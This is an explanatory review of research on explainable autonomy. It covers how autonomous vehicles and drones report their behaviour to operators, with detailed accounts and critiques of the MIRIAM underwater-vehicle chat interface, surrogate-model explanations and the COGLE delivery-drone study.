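# Explainable autonomy: designing clear explanations for autonomous drones and vehicles

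## Mental models, explanations and the parts of an autonomous vehicle

Explainable autonomy is research on making drones, underwater vehicles and self-driving cars report what they are doing and why, so that the people who operate, supervise or ride in them can form an accurate picture of how they behave. It combines methods from artificial intelligence and robotics with the psychology of how people understand machines. In a typical problem, a car stops beside a traffic cone and nobody aboard knows why. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes this happening repeatedly during tests by the self-driving company Motional. The person in the driver's seat blamed the cone, but the car stopped again after researchers removed it.

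Most work on explaining artificial intelligence deals with systems simpler than an autonomous vehicle. An image classifier takes one photograph and returns one label, such as "cyclist", and an explanation picks out the parts of the photograph that produced the label. A vehicle acts over minutes or hours, so it may turn because of a goal or plan set much earlier. Several pieces of software contribute to each movement, and a person may have to intervene within seconds. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021), a survey led from Oxford, found a large literature on explaining single neurons and single networks, but only a handful of studies on whole goal-directed systems such as vehicles.

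### From sensors to steering

Software for a self-driving car usually works in stages. Perception turns raw readings from cameras, radar and laser scanners into objects with positions, such as a lane edge, a cyclist or a parked van. Localisation works out where the vehicle is, often by comparing those readings with a map. Planning software, called the planner, selects a route and, on a shorter timescale, the next manoeuvre, such as waiting or overtaking. Control converts the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Drones and underwater vehicles need the same functions but use different sensors and motors.

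These stages matter for explanation because the same outward behaviour can start in any of them. A car may brake because perception has reported an obstacle that is not there, because the planner has chosen to wait for a real one, or because a separate emergency system has overridden the planner. "I stopped for an obstacle" would not tell an engineer which of these happened. Some designs merge the stages into one neural network, trained to turn camera images directly into speed and direction commands. Such a network keeps no readable list of objects or options that an explanation could use.

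Research has covered the stages unevenly. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2025) reviews 135 papers published between 2018 and 2023. Most concerned control or perception, and few examined planning or localisation in depth. Explanations of localisation can be simple. Omeiza and colleagues suggest that a car could continuously send its position error to an operations centre, with an alarm when the error passes a limit. Planning is harder to explain because the planner revises its choices using more data than a person can follow, and a passenger sees only that the car has changed its path.

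### What the person understands

A mental model is a person's internal picture of what a system does and how it works, which they use to predict its behaviour. The best-known version of the idea comes from the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, who argued in his 1983 book *Mental Models* that people reason by building small models of a situation in the mind and drawing conclusions from them. The person who blamed the traffic cone had a mental model of the car, which led them to predict, wrongly, that the car would not stop if the cone were absent.

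Functional understanding means knowing what a system is doing, and structural understanding means knowing how it works. If a drone is programmed to fly home when its battery runs low, an operator who knows that rule has functional understanding. An operator who also knows that the planner compares the remaining charge with the charge it estimates the flight home will need has some structural understanding, and can work out that the drone will turn back earlier if it would face a headwind on the way home. Functional understanding is often enough for routine supervision, but structural understanding is more useful when conditions change.

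Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening now, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The engineer Mica Endsley set out these three levels in the 1990s. A driver who has spent ten minutes reading email can have very poor situation awareness despite having an excellent mental model of the car.

Calibrated trust means relying on a system when it is reliable and not otherwise. Omeiza and colleagues write that people who distrust a system don't use it when it could help them, while people who overtrust it use it beyond its abilities. An explanation can therefore succeed by making a driver trust the car less, and a rise in trust alone doesn't show that anybody understands the car better.

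All of this assumes that the explanation is true. An explanation is faithful if the reason it gives is what caused the behaviour. Many explanations are post-hoc, meaning that something other than the decision-making software produces them, alongside the decision or after it. A post-hoc explanation can be faithful, for example when a program reads the planner's log, but it isn't guaranteed to be. Omeiza and colleagues raise this worry about the public driving videos that researchers use to develop explanation methods. Most show the road but don't record the car's internal state. A model trained on them may learn to give the reason a human onlooker would give, which can be sensible and fluent without being what caused the car's behaviour.

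### Lessons from older systems

Long before self-driving cars existed, expert systems applied rules that programmers had collected from human specialists, and explained a conclusion by listing the chain of rules behind it. Users often ignored these explanations, and information systems researchers wanted to know why. In *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations*, Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996) proposed that users' expertise, the type of explanation and how far users agreed with the system might all influence whether they looked for an explanation.

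Gregor and Benbasat (1999), in *Explanations from intelligent systems*, reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that people use explanations when they notice an anomaly, want to learn, or lack specific knowledge that the task requires. People skip explanations that take too much effort to obtain. Gregor and Benbasat therefore advised showing explanations automatically where this could be unobtrusive, and making them specific to the case at hand. A driver with seconds to spare will presumably tolerate much less effort than someone at a desk.

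In two later experiments, Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami (2009) showed more than 200 people examples of a system's decisions with different kinds of explanation, then tested their understanding. Answers to "why did the system do this?" improved understanding and trust, and led to better understanding than answers to "why did it not do that?" Results from driving studies are mixed. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues cite one in which "why not" answers helped understanding most. Winikoff's *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) cites another in which they helped understanding no more than "why" answers, but did help people assign accountability for a collision or near miss.

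Todd Kulesza and colleagues (2013) separated two qualities of an explanation. Completeness is how many of the possible or actual reasons the explanation gives, and soundness is how closely it matches the way the system actually works. An explanation can list every factor crudely, or describe one factor exactly and omit the rest. In a study of 17 people using a music recommender, completeness improved participants' mental models more than soundness did. When soundness was very low, participants found the explanations more mentally demanding and lost trust in them. Because the study was small and participants could read about songs at leisure, its findings are better treated as a hypothesis for vehicle design than as a rule.

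### Explainable agency

A short proposal in 2017 extended these concerns to machines that carry out long tasks by themselves. Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, had in mind a robot that receives instructions, completes a mission with little or no contact, and then answers a supervisor's questions in a debriefing. They considered this far harder than explaining separate choices as they arise, as a recommender system does. An agent with "explainable agency", in their account, needs four abilities:

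- It can explain the decisions in its plan, including the alternatives it considered, what it expected from each and why it chose one.
- It can report which actions it carried out, in more or less detail as the listener requires.
- It can explain how events departed from the plan and how it adapted, and discuss what it would have done in other circumstances.
- It can put all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar.

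To give these answers, the agent needs a store of concepts that people share, a detailed memory of its options, choices and reasons, and a way to search that memory when asked a question. Langley and colleagues knew of no system that had all of these abilities. They noted that an agent with all of them might still explain itself badly, and proposed testing whether people could predict the agent's behaviour after hearing its explanations.

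The difficulty is keeping a record of how the vehicle made its decision. A planner that searches through explicit options can record each option and the reason for rejecting it, but a neural network that maps images to a path forms no such record. Langley and colleagues already noted that the shift to statistical learning had made explanation harder.

The method can give detailed explanations when an agent has explicit goals. Winikoff studied agents programmed with beliefs, desires and intentions, arranged in a tree with goals at the top and actions at the bottom. In one example, an agent that wants coffee can use a staff card to get free but poor coffee from the kitchen, get better coffee from the office of a colleague, Ann, or buy it at a shop. The agent picks up its own card and goes to the kitchen. A full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts: it wanted kitchen coffee,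 it had a card of its own, a staff card was available, Ann was out, it preferred its own card to a colleague's, and it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

A contrastive explanation, which answers "why this and not that?", is much shorter than a full one. When asked why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, the agent answers that it had its own card and preferred to use it. The program finds the point in the tree where the branches leading to the two actions split, and leaves out the goals above both because they can't explain the difference. In 1,000 randomly generated trees, once the full explanation had more than ten parts, the median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length while the full ones kept growing.

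Winikoff then gave written descriptions of a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone to volunteers, 104 of whom remained after quality checks. Each person saw full explanations, contrastive ones or none. Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones, with a median of 3.67 against 3.17 out of 5 for the drone. But neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation, and in two of the six scenarios people who read full explanations were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than those who read none. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or too complex. The alternative used for the contrast also mattered. In one pancake scenario, the contrastive explanation covered why the robot had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, so it left out that the pancake was ready to turn, and readers preferred the full explanation.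 The study measured the trust and confidence of people reading short scenarios, so it cannot show whose mental model was more accurate, but its results count against the assumption that adding an explanation is always harmless.

### Who needs to know, and when

The people who use or work on an autonomous vehicle need explanations for different reasons. An operator directs or monitors it, often from a distance, and has to decide when to leave it alone. A safety driver, a trained person in a self-driving test car who takes over when it drives unsafely, has to make a similar decision much faster. A passenger usually has no controls and may only want to know why the car has taken an unfamiliar turn. Engineers need enough technical detail to find and repair a fault.

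Investigators work after the event and depend on what the vehicle recorded. Omeiza and colleagues illustrate this with a scenario from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, in which an unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl called Molly as she crosses a road alone. With no witnesses, only a record of what the car detected, and which road rules and signs it acted on, could help establish the cause. Their survey also lists pedestrians, other road users, regulators and insurers as people who may need an explanation.

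Researchers often don't say who their explanations are for. Of the 135 papers that Tekkesinoglu and colleagues reviewed, only 67 specified an audience: 32 addressed drivers, 8 passengers, 7 both, 16 pedestrians and 4 other vehicles. Remote operators do not appear in the count. Most of the remaining papers seemed to address technical readers who wanted to understand a model.

The Oxford survey sorts explanations by the question they answer: what the car is doing, why, why it did not do something else, and what it would do if circumstances changed. The roadmap adds questions about timing and presentation. For the content of explanations, it uses an existing three-layer scheme. A car can report its current action ("stopping"), then add the reason (the light is red) and a forecast (moving off may take longer because the crossing is crowded).

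The roadmap separates explanations given before an event from those that answer a question afterwards, and critical situations from harmless but puzzling ones. Explanations after a critical event have been studied least. Constant commentary in ordinary traffic may reassure new users, but it soon becomes overwhelming. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues therefore recommend explaining when behaviour is likely to violate expectations, that is, when the car departs from its usual conduct, the situation is rare, the person cannot see the cause, or the car has broken a rule or a stated preference. Gregor and Benbasat had reached a similar conclusion about anomalies, but now the vehicle's software must detect what would surprise somebody.

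An explanation can be text, speech, a picture on the windscreen or a vibration in the seat. The best choice depends on urgency and on what else the person is watching or listening to. Nearly all the interfaces in the review only send information from the vehicle to the person, and few let the person ask a follow-up question.

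## An underwater vehicle that answers operators' questions

MIRIAM is a chat interface that lets the operator of an underwater vehicle ask what it is doing and why. Researchers at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh built it with SeeByte, a company that makes autonomy software for such vehicles. MIRIAM grew out of work on automatic mission reports. According to the project's *Related Publications*, a 2015 prototype wrote debriefings after a mission, and a 2016 demonstration also produced them during one. The first paper on the chat interface followed in 2017. In 2018 the group used MIRIAM to test how many reasons an explanation should give, and in how much detail.

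### Why underwater vehicles are hard to supervise

An operator on a ship or ashore cannot see a vehicle working near the seabed. Radio signals fade quickly in seawater, so the vehicle communicates by sound, which carries much less data. Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues note in *Keep Me in the Loop* (2018) that operators often cannot get all the data they need for an informed decision. Messages may also arrive late or not at all. Nobody can steer a vehicle continuously over such a link, so its software has to make many of the choices.

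SeeByte's autonomy software, Neptune, starts with a list of objectives, such as an area to survey or a suspected unexploded mine to revisit. It calculates a provisional track for each vehicle, and the operator can accept the tracks or move objectives between vehicles before launch. Once under way, a vehicle may depart from its track because the current has changed, a sensor has found something worth a closer look, or another vehicle's task has temporarily closed an area. The operator may see the change on a map but not the reason for it.

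Surfacing is a common example. GPS does not work under water, so a vehicle travelling between two points may surface to fix its position and then carry on. Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States*, point out that an experienced operator could think of several reasons for such a change, while a novice might not think of any. They argue that such surprises reduce trust and lead operators to interrupt missions that were going well.

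### From status reports to explanations

MIRIAM runs beside SeeTrack, SeeByte's existing display, which has a map and a table of vehicle status. MIRIAM stores data from Neptune in a database. When the operator types a question, MIRIAM uses one set of hand-written rules to interpret it, another to select the information, and a template to turn that information into a sentence. The rules track context, so after asking where a vehicle is, the operator can ask for "its" estimated time to completion. MIRIAM also sends some messages unprompted, such as low-battery warnings.

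Robb and colleagues tested an early version with 16 people who had helped develop the existing display. This version reported status but did not explain behaviour. Each participant watched a simulated mission at eight times normal speed. The experimenter paused it at set points and asked eight questions in all, such as whether the battery would last until the vehicle reached its recovery point. Participants answered 85% of the questions correctly on average. They got their answers from the chat more often than from the map and table, although they knew the map and table well.

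Participants who relied more on the chat also had better situation awareness, as measured by their correct answers. The correlation was 0.72 after the researchers controlled for how strongly each person preferred diagrams to text. But everyone had both the chat and the display, so the study cannot show that adding the chat improved awareness. Some answers may have been easier to find in the chat.

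Several participants wanted more than status reports. One complained that MIRIAM could report a general electrical fault but could not explain what that meant. The group added definitions and explanations of behaviour to later versions.

### How MIRIAM produces an explanation

The explanations come from a method called speaking aloud, which Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) outlined in *Explain Yourself*. An expert watches videos of missions in SeeTrack and explains the vehicle's behaviour. The researchers then arrange these remarks as a decision tree. The top level describes an event as an operator would see it, such as the vehicle spiralling up to reach a shallower depth. The next level gives the possible reasons, which in this case are getting a GPS fix or moving to a preset safe depth of five metres. Lower levels add details, such as that a GPS fix at the start of a survey improves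 the quality of the data.

When an operator asks a "why" question, the program finds the event in the tree and checks the branches against the mission's current status and history. The check produces one or more possible reasons, each with a confidence value. MIRIAM describes a value above 80% as high confidence, 40% to 80% as medium, and below 40% as low. The values change as more data arrives from the vehicle, so the same question can get a firmer answer a few minutes later.

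A template then produces the sentence. The group chose templates over statistical text generation because its intended customers, such as the military and energy companies, preferred predictable wording. Informal feedback also suggested that phrases such as "it is likely" might make operators less confident in the system. This is a problem because the interface often works with incomplete data.

The same tree can answer "why not" questions. In one example, the operator notices that the vehicle has not fixed its position for some time and asks why. MIRIAM replies, with high confidence, that the vehicle is not allowed to do GPS fixes on its way to the next point. This adds to the operator's structural understanding by giving a rule about how the vehicle works, whereas the answer to a "why" question may only identify the current manoeuvre.

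Chiyah Garcia and colleagues expected the explanations to match operators' mental models because the expert came from the same group of users. The expert also helped them set the confidence thresholds. However, they give no formula for the percentages and did not test how often a "high confidence" reason was correct, which an operator would need to know when deciding whether to abort a mission.

### Three answers to the same question

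*Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) describes the experiment, in which three groups saw different versions of MIRIAM's answers. The researchers varied completeness and soundness, as Kulesza's study of a music recommender had done, but here soundness meant how far down the tree the explanation went. One group saw several detailed reasons, one saw a single detailed reason, and one saw several terse reasons. They did not test a single terse reason because they thought it would omit too much to be useful.

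One exchange begins with the operator asking why the vehicle is spiralling up, at a point when the data cannot settle the matter. The three versions respond as follows:

- **Several detailed reasons:** The vehicle may be doing a GPS fix at the start of a survey to improve the quality of the data, or it may be moving to its safe depth of five metres. Both reasons have medium confidence.
- **One detailed reason:** The vehicle is doing a GPS fix at the start of the survey to improve the quality of the data, with medium confidence. The other possibility does not appear.
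- **Several terse reasons:** The vehicle may be doing a GPS fix or moving to its safe depth. Both have medium confidence, and there is no further detail.

MIRIAM then reports that the vehicle has reached the survey area, and the operator asks again. In both detailed versions, MIRIAM now confirms with high confidence that the vehicle is doing a GPS fix to improve the data. In the terse version, it confirms only that the vehicle is doing a GPS fix. The two detailed versions therefore differ only in whether the first answer mentioned an alternative.

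That difference matters more when the first guess is wrong. In one of the three videos, new data changes the most likely reason between the first answer and the second. Someone shown only one reason would see MIRIAM replace it with another, while someone shown the full list would already know about the new reason. When reasons were tied and MIRIAM could give only one, it followed an order of preference that the expert had supplied.

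The terse answers were as true as the detailed ones. "The vehicle is doing a GPS fix" omits the purpose of the fix but accurately describes what the vehicle is doing. The researchers called this low soundness, but the experiment tested brevity, so it provides little evidence about explanations that simplify a system until they become inaccurate.

### The results from 21 experts

The 21 participants all worked on software for underwater vehicles, as operators, developers or engineers. The researchers assigned seven to each version. Participants first rated their understanding of how underwater vehicles work at 6.2 out of 7 on average, and of what the vehicles can do at 6.3. They then watched three videos, all in the same order. In each, an operator on screen questioned MIRIAM during a mission, so participants read the answers without asking anything themselves.

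After each video, participants rated whether the explanations had increased their understanding of how the vehicles work and of what the vehicles were doing. These correspond to structural and functional understanding, and the average of the two gave a general score. Participants also rated their satisfaction and whether the explanations would be worth reading. They filled in a questionnaire about trust once, at the end. The mean scores were:

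| Measure | Several detailed reasons | One detailed reason | Several terse reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| General understanding (out of 7) | 5.31 | 5.00 | 5.86 |
| How the vehicles work (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.81 | 5.57 |
| What the vehicles were doing (out of 7) | 5.57 | 5.19 | 6.14 |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 5.56 | 5.51 | 6.06 |
| Worth reading (out of 7) | 5.76 | 5.62 | 6.24 |
| Trust | 76.7% | 68.4% | 72.0% |

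Explanations with several terse reasons scored best on every measure except trust, but only the differences in understanding were statistically significant. On all three understanding scores, these explanations did better than those with one detailed reason or several. Explanations with several detailed reasons did not score significantly higher than those with one.

The trust result is weak. The version with several detailed reasons had the highest mean, but the other two versions reverse their order in the table when compared by median, with 74.3% for one detailed reason and 70.0% for several terse ones. With seven people in each group, one or two unusual scores could cause this reversal.

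Chiyah Garcia and colleagues conclude that operators should get all the possible reasons in few words. Completeness also helped in Kulesza's study, but participants there did best with explanations that were both complete and sound, whereas these experts reported more benefit when the detail was left out. Chiyah Garcia's team attributes the difference to prior knowledge. Someone who already knows why a survey starts with a GPS fix gains nothing from reading it again, and the extra words may distract them in a demanding job.

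This account is plausible and fits Winikoff's evidence that in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. But the experiment did not measure mental effort and had no novices for comparison, so it cannot show that prior knowledge was the cause. A music recommender also differs from an underwater vehicle in many other ways.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

Participants rated how much they felt they had learned, but nobody tested whether they could predict the vehicle's next move. Self-ratings are especially hard to interpret for this group, because people who already rate their knowledge above 6 out of 7 have little left to learn. A high score may mean only that an explanation was clear and pleasant to read. The study compared three styles of explanation but had no group without explanations, so it cannot show how much any of the styles helps.

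The statistics also overstate the certainty of the result. Each person rated each kind of understanding three times, once per video, and the researchers pooled these ratings. For general understanding, they report a value of 17.846 from a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the scores and compares the groups' ranks. If each of the 21 people had supplied only one score, the highest possible value would have been about 17.8 without ties, or 20 with them, and a result that high would have required almost no overlap between the groups.

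But the groups' scores overlapped a good deal, with means less than one point apart and scores within each group typically varying by about a point or more. The test therefore almost certainly treated repeated ratings from one person as if they came from different people. A generous rater then counts several times, which makes a chance difference between small groups look more reliable than it is. The terse version had the highest average, but the evidence that it would score highest again with new participants is weaker than the reported significance suggests.

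People who saw one detailed reason at a time initially scored lower on how the vehicles work, but by the last of the three videos they scored highest of the three groups. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest that single reasons might suit less urgent work, where an operator can build up knowledge gradually. But everyone saw the same video last, and it was the only one with a "why not" question, so the improvement could have come from practice or from the different question.

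### Explaining a failed mission

*Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Robb, Liu and Hastie, 2023), a later study by the same group, tested understanding more directly. The researchers recruited members of the public online and analysed responses from 238 of them. Participants watched videos of a simulated inspection robot moving around a gas station. Two practice videos showed successful missions, and five others showed failures. After each video, participants chose what had happened from a list and rated their confidence. They then read the robot's explanation and answered again, so the researchers could see whether it had moved them towards the right answer.

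Each person saw one of five styles of explanation. For a robot that stopped because its battery was low, they were:

- **Control:** The robot restates its goal of moving from one point to another.
- **Action:** It reports that it could not follow its planned path.
- **Action and history:** It adds that it had set out, then slowed to a stop.
- **Action and context:** It reports that it could not continue because it had been working hard and was low on power.
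- **Action, history and context:** It gives both the sequence of events and the low power.

Only the two styles with context made people better at identifying the failure. Reports of the action without context, with or without its history, slightly lowered the number of correct answers, but not statistically significantly. Adding history without context gave people a fuller account that still left out the cause, and it made them significantly more confident but no more accurate. For an operator about to restart a robot or send someone to fetch it, this could be worse than an explanation that leaves them unsure.

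The style that combined action, history and context produced the highest average trust, significantly above the control and the report of the action alone. Its advantage over context without history was not significant, so the evidence for adding history to an explanation that already gives the cause is mainly the higher average. Robb and colleagues argue that explanations can help rebuild trust after an error, but their questionnaire measured how much people trusted the robot, not whether they would rely on it in the right situations.

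The test of understanding is also limited, because someone who has just read that the robot was low on power can pick "low battery" from a list without learning anything else about the robot. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand and knew the true cause of each failure, whereas a real robot would have to diagnose the fault first. If the diagnosis were wrong, a clear explanation could do more harm than a vague one.

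The longest explanation did best here and terse ones did best in 2018, but the results are compatible. The terse answers in the earlier experiment still gave a cause, since "doing a GPS fix" explains why the vehicle is spiralling up, whereas the short report in the failure study that the robot could not follow its path gave none. The participants also differed, and Robb and colleagues expect that expert operators might find the long version too wordy. At a 2019 seminar, a working group that included Chiyah Garcia proposed a definition that allows for such differences. In the seminar report, *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019), a message counts as an explanation for an audience only if it makes a typical member of that audience understand.

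### Learning the reasons from the vehicle's behaviour

MIRIAM's decision tree describes how an expert understands the vehicle's behavior, which may differ from what the vehicle's code does. The explanations are therefore post-hoc, and they are faithful only where the expert is right. If a software fault made the vehicle surface, and the expert had never mentioned such a fault, the tree would have no branch for it. MIRIAM could then answer that the vehicle surfaced to get a GPS fix, and an operator who shared the expert's assumptions would probably believe it.

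The method also takes a lot of work. In *Explainable Autonomy through Natural Language*, a talk at the same seminar, Chiyah Garcia (2019) listed the manual process and the difficulty of scaling it up as disadvantages. Even an expert might find it hard to explain software that has learned its behaviour from data. SeeByte also keeps changing its software, so somebody would have to revise the tree each time.

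Konstantinos Gavriilidis, a doctoral student at Heriot-Watt, worked on an alternative called a surrogate model, a simpler model that learns to imitate the vehicle's software from records of the vehicle's state and actions. The researchers do not need access to the code, so in principle they can apply the method to different vehicles and retrain the surrogate when the software changes. Gavriilidis and colleagues first described the idea in 2022, with early results from simulation.

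Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023) reported a fuller test in *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*. They recorded ten simulated missions averaging 22.5 minutes each, which gave 5,056 examples. Each example included five facts about the vehicle's state: whether it had a plan ready, its current objective, the type of progress it was making, whether the objective was the same as before, and whether it had found an obstacle. The surrogate had to use these facts to predict which of six behaviours the vehicle was carrying out, such as surveying, holding position or avoiding an obstacle. The researchers still drew on expert knowledge, as an interview with an expert at SeeByte helped them decide which information to record.

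The researchers compared five kinds of model. A decision tree predicted the behaviour correctly 89.8% of the time, and a small neural network reached 89.9% but took about six times as long to train. They chose the tree because a person can read the conditions that lead to each prediction.

The program explains a prediction by estimating how much each input contributed to it. It uses Shapley values, which measure how far each input moves a model's output from its average output. The program stores the behaviour and its apparent cause, and a rule-based generator turns this record into a sentence. When a vehicle changes course around an obstacle, for example, the record links the new course to the obstacle. Operators can also ask "what if" questions about how the vehicle would behave if its state were different. The surrogate produces those answers, so their accuracy depends on how closely it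 imitates the vehicle.

In a trial with two real vehicles on the Charles River in Boston, the surrogate's accuracy rose to 99% on 1,331 examples. This is encouraging, since methods that work in simulation often do worse outside it. But the vehicles never had to hold position, which made the trial easier because the surrogate had often confused that behaviour with others in simulation. Both vehicles also travelled on the surface, so the trial did not test how well the method works with the poor communications that make underwater vehicles hard to supervise.

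The surrogate could also predict a vehicle's behaviour correctly but explain it wrongly. For example, it could correctly predict that a vehicle is surveying by relying on information that the vehicle's own software never used for that decision. Gavriilidis and colleagues measured whether the surrogate's predictions matched the vehicle's behaviour. They did not check the stated causes against the vehicle's code, and they had evaluated the system with people only informally.

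In one of the researchers' own examples, the program generated a false explanation. The vehicle had already started a survey, but the recorded type of progress caused the surrogate to predict the wrong behaviour. The Shapley values attributed the prediction entirely to the current objective, so an engineer who relied on them would have looked for the problem in the wrong place. The researchers suspect that the surrogate lacked some internal state that the vehicle's software used to move from one behaviour to the next. All the errors in the river trial were confusions between surveying and travelling, which they also attribute to missing information.

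Gavriilidis's doctoral thesis, *Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents* (2025), extends this work to language models. Gavriilidis used both surrogates and language models to approximate a vehicle's autonomy, and reports satisfactory performance from each. He also compares explanations written by language models with ones from templates, covers causal, contrastive and counterfactual explanations, and evaluates which styles users prefer and which most improve situation awareness.

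Language models would remove much of the work of writing templates and could handle questions that nobody had planned for. But they do not keep the fixed wording that MIRIAM's customers asked for in 2018. While a template can only repeat the recorded reason, which may itself be wrong, a language model can also add a plausible reason that is not in the record. An operator who cannot see the vehicle and communicates with it over a slow acoustic link would have few ways to notice.

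## Helping people choose between two delivery drones

COGLE, short for COmmon Ground Learning and Explanation, is a research system that explains the behaviour of simulated drones carrying supplies over mountains. For each mission, a person has to choose the better of two imperfect drones. The Palo Alto Research Center in California led the project, with partners including Carnegie Mellon University and the Army Cyber Institute at West Point. Stefik, Youngblood and colleagues (2021) report in *Explaining autonomous drones* that explanations shown after people had chosen did little to teach them to choose well by themselves.

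MIRIAM's operators ask about a vehicle already under way, while a COGLE user has to choose between two drones by judging how each will cope with a mission it has not yet flown.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded COGLE through an explainable AI programme that began in 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes how the agency expected people to use explanations of autonomous vehicles. An operator sends a vehicle on a series of missions, gets an explanation of its behaviour in an after-action review, and then decides which future tasks to give it. Under this plan, an explanation is useful only if the operator learns something from it that applies to future missions.

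### Why the choice is hard

*Cognitive-Level Salience for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version of the missions. A fixed-wing drone has to find a lost hiker and drop some combination of food, water, first-aid supplies and communication equipment. The drone must keep moving forward and can turn and change height only within limits. Its height affects what its sensors detect and how a package falls, and the terrain below affects whether the package survives.

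These rules interact. A height that clears a ridge safely may be wrong for a drop, and a drone that starts its descent too late cannot stop in midair to correct the mistake. Whether a detour is worthwhile depends on the ground along the way and on what the hiker needs.

In the 2019 version, the drone has 15 possible moves at each step: five directions, each combined with climbing, descending or staying level. Ten steps allow about 577 billion sequences of moves, including those that crash into a tree. The user compares only two plans, but has to judge how all the parts of each plan work together.

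Such problems, which Stefik and colleagues call combinatorial, are hard to learn from examples. If ten features of a mission matter and each can take two values, such as a wooded or an open drop site, there are 1,024 kinds of mission. If each feature always had the same effect, a person could learn ten effects and add them up. But when the effect of one feature depends on the others, a lesson from one mission may be wrong for the next.

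### How COGLE explains the two drones

COGLE gives three kinds of explanation, called "What", "Why" and "Where". The "What" explanation compares in words what each drone does on the mission. In the design that Gunning and Aha describe, the software traces a drone's actions on a map and divides the flight path into segments that it can explain. The "Where" explanation highlights risks on the map, especially obstacles that the user may have overlooked.

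The "Why" explanation needs more than the flight plans. A plan may show that a drone drops its package from a great height, but not whether the drone chose that height for this mission or always drops from there. COGLE therefore explains the difference between the drones by their competencies, or what each can do. It infers these from counterfactual experiments, which in their basic form change one feature of a mission and run the drone again to see whether its behaviour changes as it should. Researchers also use simulated counterfactuals to find the causes of a self-driving car's actions.

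Somers and colleagues use an invented example to show why a single mission can be misleading. In it, faulty software chooses what to load on the drone. It always loads food and communication equipment and never loads water, whatever the hiker needs. If the hiker doesn't need water, the result looks correct. The fault appears only when somebody asks what the software would have loaded for a thirsty hiker.

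Their program looks for such faults using only the software's behaviour. It stores all 16 combinations of needs with their outcomes, and predicts the outcome of a new case from similar stored cases. In simplified form, the prediction is V = Σ Pᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the outcome of stored case i and Pᵢ is a weight that grows with its similarity to the new case. For each need, the program then calculates how much V would change if that need changed slightly. Somers and colleagues call this derivative the salience of the need.

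In one test the hiker had not asked for water, and the program correctly predicted that the software would load none. But every need, including water, had zero salience for that prediction. This strongly suggests that nothing the hiker asks for affects whether the software loads water. An operator could find the fault this way without access to the code, although the prototype displayed only numbers and graphs, so the operator would have to draw the conclusion.

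Unlike MIRIAM's decision tree, a counterfactual experiment can reveal a weakness that no expert thought to mention. It can still miss a weakness that appears only in untested conditions, and there are so many possible missions that the tests are likely to leave such gaps. A competency describes what a drone can do but not the calculation behind it, so it adds more to functional than to structural understanding.

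### From a plan to an explanation

An invented mission that follows the simulator's rules can show how the three explanations fit together. A hiker who needs water is waiting in a clearing behind a ridge. Drone A flies straight over the ridge and drops the package from its cruising height. Drone B goes round through a valley, descends and drops the package from lower down.

The "What" explanation would show that drone A arrives sooner and drone B drops the package from a lower height. The "Why" explanation would use test missions with other drop sites, in which B descended before each drop and A never did. The "Where" explanation would mark the trees beside B's route through the valley. B is the better choice if the package is likely to break when dropped from A's height.

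Now suppose that tall trees surround the clearing. B may crash as it descends, so A may be the better choice, even though the drones' competencies have not changed. A user who had concluded from the first mission that B is the better drone would choose wrongly. It would be more useful to have learned that B descends before a drop, but the user would still have to work out how the trees affect that descent.

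### What people learned

COGLE's user study tested whether explanations helped people predict how well the drones would perform. Participants chose the better of the two drones for a mission, then received explanations. Stefik and colleagues call this a model induction study because participants had to build their own model of the drones from the missions and explanations they saw. The study measured whether they learned to pick the better drone by themselves.

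The explanations had only a small effect. In the paper's preprint, Stefik and colleagues add that the explanations did not teach participants to weigh the many factors in a complex mission as well as the AI pilots did. The pilots were software built for these missions, so a person could have a useful mental model of both drones and still not match them.

Choosing the better drone also requires users to know what each drone can do and to apply that knowledge to the terrain and the goal. A low score could come from failing at either step. Some participants may have learned that one drone never descends before a drop but been unable to work out when this matters. Asking about single competencies, or asking participants to predict a drone's next action, would help distinguish these failures.

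DARPA's wider results may explain the difficulty. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* summarises user studies from across the programme, with a total of 12,700 participants. Explanations could improve people's performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need help, but the mental effort of interpreting explanations could also make performance worse. COGLE's task was hard enough, because users had to absorb two plans, two sets of competencies and a map of risks, and then remember what might apply to a different mission.

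### Before or after the decision

Stefik and colleagues concluded that they had tested explanations in the wrong setting. They propose showing explanations before the decision, so that the person and the AI can judge the mission together. The AI would recommend a drone, and the explanation would help the person decide whether to trust that recommendation. The person would no longer have to remember lessons from earlier missions or weigh every factor as well as the AI does.

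The published paper presents this proposal as a reflection on the results, and the preprint describes what users "would receive" in a variation of the task. However, a later review, *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), says that explanations before the decision were especially beneficial in COGLE because the operator could make changes before the drone acted. The chance to make changes is a good argument for the design, but the study's small effect came from explanations given after the decision, so it can't show that earlier ones would have done better.

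The proposal also changes what counts as success. An explanation works as decision support when a person chooses well with it on the screen, even if they could not do so without it.

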